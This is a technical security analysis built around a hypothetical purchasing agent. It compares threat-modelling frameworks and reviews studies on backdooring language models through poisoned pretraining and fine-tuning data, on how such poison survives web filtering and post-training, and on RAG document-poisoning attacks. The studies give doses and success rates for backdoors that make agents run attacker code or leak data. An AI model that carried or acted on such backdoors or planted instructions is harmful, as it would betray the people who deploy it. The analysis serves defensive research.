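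Each of the seven layers has its own list of threats, 50 in all, and poisoned data appears in four of the lists. Huang warns that attackers could poison the model and its data, the datasets used to evaluate an agent, the data that feeds its monitoring system, or the data behind AI tools that look for intruders. This supports the argument for a shared map, because a monitoring team might never think of its own logs as a target for poisoning, yet false logs could hide an attack on the document store.

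### Threats to models and data

The lists for the first two layers cover most of the attacks in which provenance matters:

| Layer | Threat | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Adversarial examples | Crafts inputs that make the model go wrong |
| | Model stealing | Copies the model by sending it many queries |
| | Backdoors | Hides behaviour that a trigger sets off |
| | Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data |
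| | Training-data poisoning | Adds malicious data to the training set |
| | Reprogramming | Turns the model to a harmful purpose |
| Data operations | Data poisoning | Manipulates training data to change the agent's behaviour |
| | Data exfiltration | Steals data from the stores |
| | Model inversion or extraction | Uses queries to reconstruct training data or copy the model |
| | Denial of service | Cuts the agent off from its data |
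| | Data tampering | Changes data in storage or in transit |
| | Compromised RAG pipelines | Inserts malicious code or data into the processing of documents |

Training-data poisoning and copying a model through queries are in both lists. This makes some sense, because the data team handles the files and the machine-learning team sees the effects on the model. The duplication might prompt both teams to look for poison, or let each assume that the other is doing so. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, uses its own rule for such cases, assigning a threat to Layer 1 only if the threat depends on how the model behaves.

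The lists also mix causes with effects. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, so a company that counted them as separate risks could end up with two plans for the same attack. Agent memory isn't listed by name, although a false note that the agent retrieves later would fit under either data tampering or compromised RAG pipelines.

Huang's main example of an attack across layers begins in the infrastructure, Layer 4. An attacker exploits a flaw in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and gains access to a running agent. The attacker then uses the agent's access to put malicious data into its data store, in Layer 2. The next update trains the model on that data, which compromises the model in Layer 1.

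This attack wouldn't affect the purchasing company's rented model unless its developer trains on customers' files, but it would affect the invoice classifier, which the company retrains on the document store. Fixing the container afterwards would leave the false invoices in the store, and deleting the invoices would leave their effects in the classifier. But the company could stop the attack at several points. If the agent has read-only access to approved documents, the intruder can't use it to edit them. If the training software checks the store's root hash against the signed one, it will reject the altered files.

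Attacks can also travel in the other direction. According to a summary by Augment Code, a company that makes coding tools, a February 2026 follow-up from the Alliance holds that the most dangerous paths start at Layer 1 and cascade through to Layer 4 and beyond. For example, a backdoored model could issue a harmful command, which the agent's software then runs on a company server.

### Six steps for the purchasing agent

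MAESTRO's process has six steps. A team breaks the system into layers, looks for threats within each one, and then for threats that cross between them. It ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans how to reduce them, and then puts the controls in place and keeps watching for new threats.

For the first two steps, the company could use a public playbook from February 2026, which, according to its *Overview*, builds on MAESTRO and a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. *MAESTRO Layers*, another part of the playbook, suggests questions for each layer. For data operations, the questions include who can change the source documents and whether agents share memory. A first attempt might produce this table:

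| Layer | Asset | Threat | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models | Invoice classifier | Forged invoices enter the next update | Machine-learning team | Check training files against a signed hash; keep the last good version |
| 1. Models | Rented model | A backdoor favours one supplier | Purchasing manager, who depends on the developer | Ask for training-data assurances and scan results; compare the agent's choices with a buyer's |
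| 2. Data | Supplier documents | Someone adds a false price list | Data team | Verify the source before adding a file; give the agent read-only access |
| 2. Data | Agent's notes | A false note returns as a trusted record | Data team | Store the source and trust label with each note |
| 3. Frameworks | Payment tool | The agent passes on an account number from an invoice | Software developers | Accept only accounts in the supplier register |
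| 4. Infrastructure | Containers and passwords | An intruder takes over a running agent | Platform engineers | Sign containers; give each service its own limited password |
| 5. Monitoring | Record of tool calls | An intruder deletes the evidence | Security team | Keep a log, under a separate account, that nobody can edit |
| 6. Compliance | Rules for changing bank details | One employee changes an account and approves the payment | Finance | Require two people |
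| 7. Ecosystem | Contact with suppliers | A thief poses as a supplier | Buyers | Confirm changes through a known contact |

Whoever is responsible for the rented model in the second row can't inspect it, which limits what the exercise can achieve. The entry is still useful because it gives that person a reason to raise the matter before the company renews its contract.

MAESTRO's six steps don't include naming an owner, so the company has to add an owner column itself. The omission is strange, because much of the case for a shared map rests on the gaps between teams. Layer 6 also needs adapting. The threats Huang lists there mostly concern AI agents that do security work, which this company doesn't have, while the playbook broadens the layer to include access rules and separation of duties.

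In the third step, the teams trace how one row could lead to another. *MAESTRO Layers* says this step typically yields the most valuable findings, but gives no evidence. The teams might notice that an intruder who took over the agent in Layer 4 could write false notes in Layer 2 and label them as trusted. They could prevent this by having a separate program assign the labels.

In the fourth step, the teams could score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. If they gave a forged invoice 4 for each, it would score 16. The attack from the container to the classifier might get 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, scoring 10, and a backdoor in the rented model might get 1 and 5, scoring 5. The backdoor's score would be little more than a guess, because the company can't estimate its likelihood. Scoring each row separately can also hide the value of an easy fix. An agent's unnecessary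 permission to edit files may look minor on its own, but removing it would break the longer attack.

The fifth and sixth steps turn the table into tasks for each team. Many of those tasks use ordinary software. For the data layer, Microsoft (2026) recommends features of its SQL database such as restricted permissions, a ledger that reveals tampering, and tables that keep earlier versions of each record. Microsoft acknowledges that the database can't itself identify poisoned entries in a search index. The playbook's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* expands the six steps to ten phases, adding an analysis of likely attackers, a check of the controls against the actual code, and a review of the remaining risks.

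### Version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which came out on 22 June, increases the number of layers from seven to ten and groups them into three domains. A companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), describes the architecture behind it:

- **Layers 1 to 3:** Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge
- **Layers 4 to 7:** Agency, Environment, and Execution
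- **Layers 8 to 10:** Governance and Accountability

Models and data appear to belong to the first domain, as "intelligence" and "knowledge", alongside the infrastructure that used to be Layer 4. Huang's example of an attack that moves from a container through the data store to the model would then take place entirely within that domain. If a company put one person in charge of each domain, the same person would be responsible for defending against every stage of the attack.

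The new version also gives more prominence to shared controls. Its layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management apply across the other layers and enforce what the Alliance calls a centralised "Trust Control Plane". In the original, only security and compliance applied across every layer. A shared identity system could help with provenance, because a signature on a document is useful only if the company can tell whose key made it.

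The Cloud Security Alliance labels version 2 as a document for open peer review, so its details may change. Comments closed on 10 July for the Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which covers the management of the same ten layers, and a final version is to follow. The seven-layer version is still in use, as in *Beyond the Mandate*, from August. Anyone who assigns a threat to "Layer 4" should therefore say which version they mean, because the number refers to a different part of the system in each.

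### A list of risks, a catalogue of techniques and a longer STRIDE

MAESTRO maps a system's parts, while other frameworks have different purposes. The false note in the purchasing agent's memory shows how the frameworks could work together. MAESTRO places the note in the data layer and assigns it an owner.

The OWASP list helps a team check that it hasn't forgotten a common problem. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced ten risks and illustrated most of them with an incident. The risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list had the broadest coverage of the frameworks scored in *Security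 Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), at 65.3% of the threats considered.

Two of the ten are especially relevant to provenance. The supply-chain entry covers components that an agent loads as it works, and its example is an exploit of the connector that lets agents use GitHub. The entry for memory and context poisoning covers the false note. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains that this entry includes document stores and the model's context as well as memory, and that the effects of poisoning can spread between sessions and agents.

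OWASP's agentic list has no separate entry for poisoned training data, but the 2026 edition of its list for applications that use language models has separate entries for supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in search indexes, as SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. A company that trains its own classifier would need to consult both lists.

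MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods real attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, organises it by tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. According to Augment Code, version 5.4.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies. Once the purchasing company's security team has found the agent's notes on the map, it could use ATLAS to choose realistic attacks to test against them. The catalogue is less helpful for deciding who should look after the notes.

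*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an "A" to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe tool use. It also aims to automate the analysis. Three models that can read images each examine a diagram of the system and list the threats. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then combines their answers into one threat model with suggested defences.

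Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the image models on two-thirds of a set of about 1,200 computer-generated examples and kept the rest for validation and testing. Before this training, one model found only a prompt injection risk in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. Another learned to recommend hashing the agent's memory and tracking its provenance, which would help with the false note. However, the evaluation relies on sample outputs and training curves, and gives no rates for missed threats or false alarms. Error was up to three times as high on the validation examples as on the training examples. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, which means the models may have learned quirks of the training examples. ASTRIDE could produce a first draft for a team to correct, but the team shouldn't take a clean result as evidence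 that a system is safe.

A company can combine these frameworks. Bishop Fox advises using STRIDE and MAESTRO together, and the playbook's *Templates* include a card for each threat with space for its layer and STRIDE category.

### The missing provenance control

Huang criticises older frameworks for neglecting the AI supply chain, including the lack of provenance tracking for training data, but Huang's list of mitigations has no provenance control either. The list includes broad measures such as system-wide monitoring, simulated attacks and training models to resist adversarial inputs. For individual layers, Huang recommends tailoring controls to the threats "as listed above", without specifying those controls. The closest Huang comes to a provenance control is advice to clean and validate the data that self-learning agents train on, which concerns the data's content and not its origin.

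The playbook fills part of the gap. For Layer 2, its *Mitigation Catalog* recommends tracking data from its source to the search index, checking documents with checksums and signatures, rejecting anonymous submissions, and using storage that reveals any change. For Layer 1, it recommends restricting access to fine-tuning and keeping old versions of the model, but it has no control for recording where training data came from. The Alliance's short summary of version 2 doesn't mention provenance, though a summary of that length would omit most individual controls.

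The catalogue also classifies provenance tracking as a deterrent, a measure that discourages attackers. It advises teams to have at least one preventive and one detective control for every serious threat, so a team could follow that advice fully without ever tracking provenance.

This classification undervalues lineage records, because the catalogue's own recovery plan depends on them. Under that plan, teams respond to a poisoning attack by isolating the bad data and redoing every decision that used it. The purchasing company can't do that without knowing which decisions those were. The company would do better to treat lineage records as a requirement for recovery in both layers, and to make the machine-learning team responsible for the records covering the classifier's training data.

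## How much poisoned training data is needed, and does later training remove it?

Keeping lineage records for training data takes effort, so a developer may ask whether a few poisoned pages among billions do any harm. If a model learns a backdoor only when poisoned documents make up some minimum share of its data, a large corpus gives some protection, because the attacker has to plant more of them as the corpus grows. A larger corpus doesn't help if a small fixed number of documents is enough.

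If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to install a backdoor, a filter would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose 100 poisoned documents did no harm but a few hundred installed a backdoor. A filter that received 100,000 poisoned documents would then have to remove 99.9% of them. In the fine-tuning test described earlier, the best detector missed more than half of the poisoned data. A developer who can't build a much better detector has a strong reason to control where the documents come from.

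Developers choose post-training data more carefully than web pages, and post-training might erase what the model learned from poisoned pages. If it did, only people who use base models directly would need to worry. The purchasing company rents a finished model, so it needs to know which effects of poisoning remain after post-training.

### A few hundred documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning study up to that time. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. The poison taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

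Four model sizes and three doses make 12 combinations. The team added another 12 by training the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, since training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next:

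perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 was already enough to make the text clearly worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models. One hundred documents didn't reliably backdoor any of them.

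The 13-billion-parameter model saw 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion in total. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, an average of 1,680 each, so the poison made up

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

of its training data. The smallest model saw 12 billion tokens, of which the same documents made up 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest model and the largest, yet the attack still worked. If the share had been decisive, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model.

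For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.93 trillion tokens), an attacker would have to get about 124,000 documents of that length past the filters if the share needed stays at 0.0035%, but only 250 if the number needed stays constant. Nobody has published a test on a corpus that large.

Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier studies found harder to instil. The team chose gibberish output partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, so the main result gives no evidence about whether post-training would have removed the backdoor.

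The attacker's main difficulty may be getting any poisoned page into the corpus, rather than getting in enough of them. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

### From gibberish to commands

A purchasing agent that wrote gibberish whenever a certain supplier came up would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't make a thief any money. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which a command-line agent downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever it meets a trigger.

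The experiment used models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Only the data for this stage was poisoned. The models then went through post-training on clean data, with about 144,000 example answers, 9,369 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The experiment used two kinds of trigger. The rare string hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary string already appears in folder names on the target's computers, so a user can set it off with a routine request, and the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the model is in use.

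The table gives the average success rate over three runs after all the post-training, when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data:

| Model | Ordinary string, at least one success in 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
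| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figures count a request as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense for an agent with thousands of users. The single-attempt figures are the better measure of the risk in any one request, and they are much lower for the rare string.

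The successes were also unevenly spread. If every attempt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

of the time. The actual figure was 10.5%, so a minority of requests set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did. A security team that tried the right trigger on a handful of requests could still miss it.

Ordinary checks wouldn't have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. Poison written as ordinary prose also worked far better than poison written as sample conversations, so a filter that looked for chat transcripts would have missed the more effective kind.

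### Comparing the doses

In this experiment, a poison rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. That is roughly 240 times as many tokens as the 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish study contained.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, mostly in single runs. The best-known result used the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus. The agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of requests, but in only 0.07% of individual attempts, or about 22 of 32,000. It never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the few successes came from the backdoor.

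With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues found no surviving backdoor in any of five runs, which covered all three model sizes and, between them, both triggers. This looks like a contradiction of the earlier study until one compares the lengths of the documents:

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Reliable gibberish, before any post-training |
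| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | Command on 0.07% of single attempts, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, five runs | 250 | 50,000 | No commands after post-training |

The 2,500 documents contained about as much text as Anthropic's 250. The five failed runs used an eighth as much, so they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic's amount would work. Comparing the 2,500 documents with Anthropic's 250 suggests that a similar amount of poisoned text is much less effective when the goal is a harmful action from a finished agent. The two studies differed in both the difficulty of the behaviour and the post-training, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

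For planning purposes, "250 documents can backdoor a model" is a fair summary of attacks that make a model output gibberish, but it is too strong for attacks on an agent that runs commands. If a reliable attack on an agent needs hundreds of thousands of documents, a filter that catches 90% of them would force the attacker to plant millions. But Hu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary string trigger at 2,500 documents on their largest model. This is the most important missing test, because that trigger worked so much better at the high dose.

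The small-dose results are also too noisy to locate a threshold. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 50,000 documents produced a lower success rate (0.8%) than 2,500 did. Even at the full dose, success rates in the three runs with the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that success rose with model size and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. However, all three models in the main experiment saw the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. Part of the rise could come from that ratio rather than from size. Olmo 3's corpus has about 185 tokens for each parameter of its 32-billion-parameter model, which is closest to the ratio for the smallest model, the least vulnerable in the experiment. In separate single runs with roughly equal ratios, 50,000 documents and the rare string gave success rates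 of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% as the models got larger, which is not a consistent trend that can be extrapolated to larger models.

### Getting through the crawl

In both studies, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. Poison planted on the web would first have to survive collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how likely comments on web pages are to do so. To avoid harming real sites, its researchers inserted the comments into saved pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through the open-source filters used to prepare Olmo 3's data.

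| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each percentage applies to what was left after the previous step, so multiplying them gives the overall chance:

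0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages, which the study describes as feasible with automated commenting. Getting 2,500 in would take 1.9 million attempts, and 500,000 would take about 385 million. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Even so, 500,000 poisoned pages look very hard to deliver this way without somebody noticing, though 250 do not.

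These estimates could be too high. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let people post without creating an account, and the researchers couldn't see what spam protection the sites ran on their servers. They also tested only one set of filters, and stricter filters would let less through.

Attackers may be unable to get text into the corpus through other routes, such as advertising. The researchers looked at more than a million advertising slots on saved pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they loaded pages in a real browser, they found no advertiser text that the crawler could collect.

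Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. In a small test, rewriting preserved 65.3% of planted claims that one company was better than another, but only 6.7% of trigger strings and about 1% of gibberish. Rewriting could therefore be a useful defence against the kind of poison in Anthropic's study, but it is less likely to remove biased opinions. The test didn't cover triggers made of ordinary words, which may survive more often.

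The study also recommends handling comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. Both measures require a more detailed record of the text's origin than a web address.

### Smaller datasets, fewer examples

Post-training datasets are thousands of times smaller than pretraining corpora, and an attacker with access to one may need very few poisoned examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from recordings of other agents. For example, the purchasing company might record a stronger agent handling orders and train a small model on the recordings to get a cheaper agent of its own.

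Boisvert and colleagues tested three points at which an attacker could interfere:

- **The recordings.** The company buys or downloads a dataset that contains poisoned examples.
- **The base model.** The company starts from a downloaded model that already has a backdoor, and trains it on clean recordings.
- **The websites and tools.** The stronger agent reads planted instructions while making the recordings and obeys them. The company then trains its new agent on the result.

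In the third case, the recordings are authentic and show an agent doing the wrong thing, so nobody has to tamper with the company's files.

The attacks aimed to make the agent leak confidential information. In a test based on customer service for an online shop, the researchers added poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones. The attack had no effect with 40 poisoned examples and succeeded only 1% of the time with 80, but it succeeded 97.1% of the time with 100. With about 45,000 examples of web browsing, the attack first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples and succeeded 99.1% of the time at 454. Because the success rate rises so steeply, a small test that finds no harm from one number of poisoned examples gives little assurance about a slightly larger number.

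Poisoning through websites and tools also worked. The trained agents obeyed the planted instructions 100% of the time in the shop test, up from 17% before this training, and about 92% of the time in the browsing test, up from 41%. The agents were already vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection, which accounts for some of the final success.

The defences performed badly. Boisvert and colleagues screened the directly poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most in the shop test also flagged 52% of the clean examples, because the tasks involved addresses and card numbers. One guardrail caught 69% of the recordings of poisoned websites with no false alarms, but that would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples, above the 225 at which the browsing attack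 began to work. A detector that examines a model's weights caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Kerkoporta* that a backdoor in a modern coding agent can require far more poisoned data. In their scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to download. The backdoors could delete the user's project, leak the commands the user typed or give the attacker access to the computer.

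The researchers trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean examples plus varying numbers of poisoned ones, then tested them on software projects that weren't in the training data. When the poisoned examples numbered 10% of the clean total or less, the attack never worked on these projects. At 25%, or about 600 poisoned examples, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the effect. At 50%, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time.

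The test tasks help reconcile the two sets of results. Boisvert and colleagues tested agents on tasks from the same shop or the same family of websites as the training data. Syros and colleagues also ran tests on tasks like those in training, and there the attack worked at least 86% of the time with 600 poisoned examples. A hundred examples may be enough only when the agent's job closely resembles its training, as it does for a purchasing agent that a company has trained on purchasing.

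The amount of poisoned data matters when an attacker is slipping examples into somebody else's training set. An attacker who publishes a whole model can poison half of its training set, because nobody else checks it.

On 12 November, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the warning isn't independent confirmation of its results.

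### What later training removes

Several of these experiments measured the same behaviour before and after further training on clean data:

| Experiment | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, ordinary string | Preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | Preference training and reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 10.5% |
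| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 1.3 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on chat and safety examples | 19.0 points of bias | 2.6 points of bias |

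The first five rows give attack success rates, using the 32-attempt measure for Hu and colleagues. The backdoors hardly changed. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic that found the same result for several kinds of safety training.

Boisvert and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Their reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing tasks and never showed it the trigger. The agent's task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but nothing in the training penalised its response to the trigger. Even adding the trigger might not have helped, since an agent could leak a customer's details and still be rewarded for completing the order.

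Fine-tuning on clean data was no more effective. After Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in an airline customer-service test and every time in the browsing test. However, those models had learned from data in which a quarter or half of the examples were poisoned, so their backdoors were unusually strong. Repeating the test with the weakest backdoor that works would be useful.

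In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the first round of post-training made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string had an average success rate of 30%, with runs ranging from 1% to 85%. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the average was 92%. The base model had learned the association but not how to act as an agent. A developer who tested the base model and found little could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was safe.

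The poison in the last row of the table differs from the others in having no trigger. It made models favour one company over another, such as one carmaker over its rival. This may be the most relevant behaviour for the purchasing company, because limits on an agent's actions wouldn't stop it from preferring one approved supplier over another. Larger models kept less of this bias after fine-tuning. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%.

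Hu and colleagues found the opposite about size. A triggered behaviour may stay inactive while the developer trains the model on other things, whereas a general preference may be easier to disturb. But the studies also differed in model size, amount of text and post-training data. The evidence on bias is also weaker, since the score used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of companies, and a remaining bias of 2.6 points could be noise.

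On present evidence, developers shouldn't rely on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor. Whether it removes a general bias is less certain. Hu and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can guarantee clean data, controls on what the agent can do are the more practical defence. They still want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security.

### The experiment that is missing

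The public evidence doesn't cover models close to the ones companies rent. The gibberish result covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but not the effect of post-training. The command result includes post-training, but only for models of up to 4 billion parameters. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a 32-billion-parameter model, but only during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also left out midtraining, which comes just before post-training. Another 100 billion tokens of clean text at that stage, as in Olmo 3, might weaken a backdoor or have no effect on it.

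A useful first step would be to do five training runs with each trigger at 2,500 documents, to see whether the 1.4% result was typical and whether the ordinary string works at that dose. Hu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model in four and a half days on 16 processors, and post-training added about 100 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate in the Olmo 3 cost estimate, one complete run would cost less than $4,000, and all ten would cost less than $40,000.

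Settling the larger question would require training models of several sizes, perhaps 4, 13, 32 and 70 billion parameters, all at the same high ratio of text to parameters that commercial developers use. At each size, researchers would compare a fixed number of poisoned documents with a fixed share, using documents of the same length. The poison would include both a trigger that causes an action and a general bias towards one company. Researchers would add it before filtering the data, take every model through midtraining and full post-training, and test after each stage, reporting results for both single and repeated attempts.

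At Olmo 3's reported cost, nine training runs at 32 billion parameters (three doses of poisoned data, three runs each) would cost about $25 million. Researchers could save money by planting several unrelated backdoors in one model, each with its own dose, after using small models to check that the backdoors don't interfere with each other. A leading developer could afford the experiment, though it would have to keep the poisoned models off the internet.

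If the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed constant as models and corpora grew, developers would need either near-perfect filters or much better records of who wrote their training data. If the number grew in proportion to the corpus, a large corpus would offer real protection, and post-training data would deserve most of the attention. If backdoors faded during midtraining, the many developers who already do midtraining would already have a defence.

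## Can poisoned documents and memories still mislead a defended agent?

An attacker may be able to poison the purchasing company's document store just by emailing a forged price list. The agent could read it the same afternoon, with no further training in between that might weaken its effect. Poisoning a rented model takes longer, because the attacker has to get text into the developer's training data months in advance.

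### Getting retrieved and being believed

A planted passage has two hurdles to clear. The retrieval system must select it for the question, and the model must then believe it over everything else it reads. The attack success rate is roughly the product of the two probabilities:

attack success rate ≈ P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured both in an ordinary RAG system running GPT-5-mini. For each of 921 questions, Korn added one false passage in plain prose to a store of 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia. The retriever selected the false passage for about 61.5% of the questions, and in those cases the model gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. The product is 32%, and the measured success rate was 32.8%. (The model occasionally reached the same wrong answer without seeing the passage.)

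A huge store gives little protection, because the model reads only the few top-ranked passages. The standard demonstration is PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2024. One of their test sets was Natural Questions, which has factual questions and 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages to search. They planted five texts for each target question, and the system retrieved five passages. Korn reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and datasets.

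| For one target question | Planted | Total | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the store | 5 | 2,681,473 | 0.0002% |
| Passages the model reads, if all five rank highest | 5 | 5 | 100% |

PoisonedRAG showed that an attacker can control which passages the model receives, but it was a weak test of how a model handles conflicting evidence. When all five passages are false, the model has nothing true to compare them with.

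### One document instead of five

Later attacks plant a single document. CorruptRAG (2025) also tries to discredit the true passages the model reads alongside that document. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by presenting the falsehood as a recent correction to accepted knowledge and supporting it with invented events and endorsements.

Tests of the attack used four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a large collection of search questions, with 100 from each. The system retrieved five passages per question.

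| Dataset | Passages in the full collection | Clean passages in the test | Planted share of the test store | ToxicRAG's success rate | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 115–127 | 44–47% | 86–91% | 80–83% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 200 | 33% | 74–80% | 67–70% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 9,139 | 1.1% | 61–63% | 58–62% |

The third and fourth columns show why the headline figures are hard to apply to a real store. Each question had one planted document, but all 100 planted documents shared an index with very few clean ones. On Natural Questions, 47% of retrieved passages were planted. At most one in five retrieved passages could have been the document planted for that question, so the other planted passages were aimed at different questions and displaced true ones.

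MS-MARCO is the most realistic of the three tests. At least one planted document reached the model for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, which suggests that the model nearly always followed a planted document when it received one. Lu and colleagues also ran the attack on HotpotQA stores of up to 100,000 clean passages and found that its success rate varied less with store size than that of CorruptRAG's simpler version. But each result comes from a single run, and even the largest store held only 2% of the full collection.

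Lu and colleagues tested no defences and explicitly leave this to future work. ToxicRAG provides good evidence that a well-written falsehood can mislead small models, but much less evidence about how often such a document would be retrieved from a store of millions.

### Rerankers and knowledge graphs

Many retrieval systems include a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Companies install rerankers to get better answers, but they also block many older attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reranker on clean data only, planted five documents per question, retrieved 100 candidates and passed the reranker's top five to the model. On Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that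 of CorruptRAG's more fluent version from 85.0% to 27.2%.

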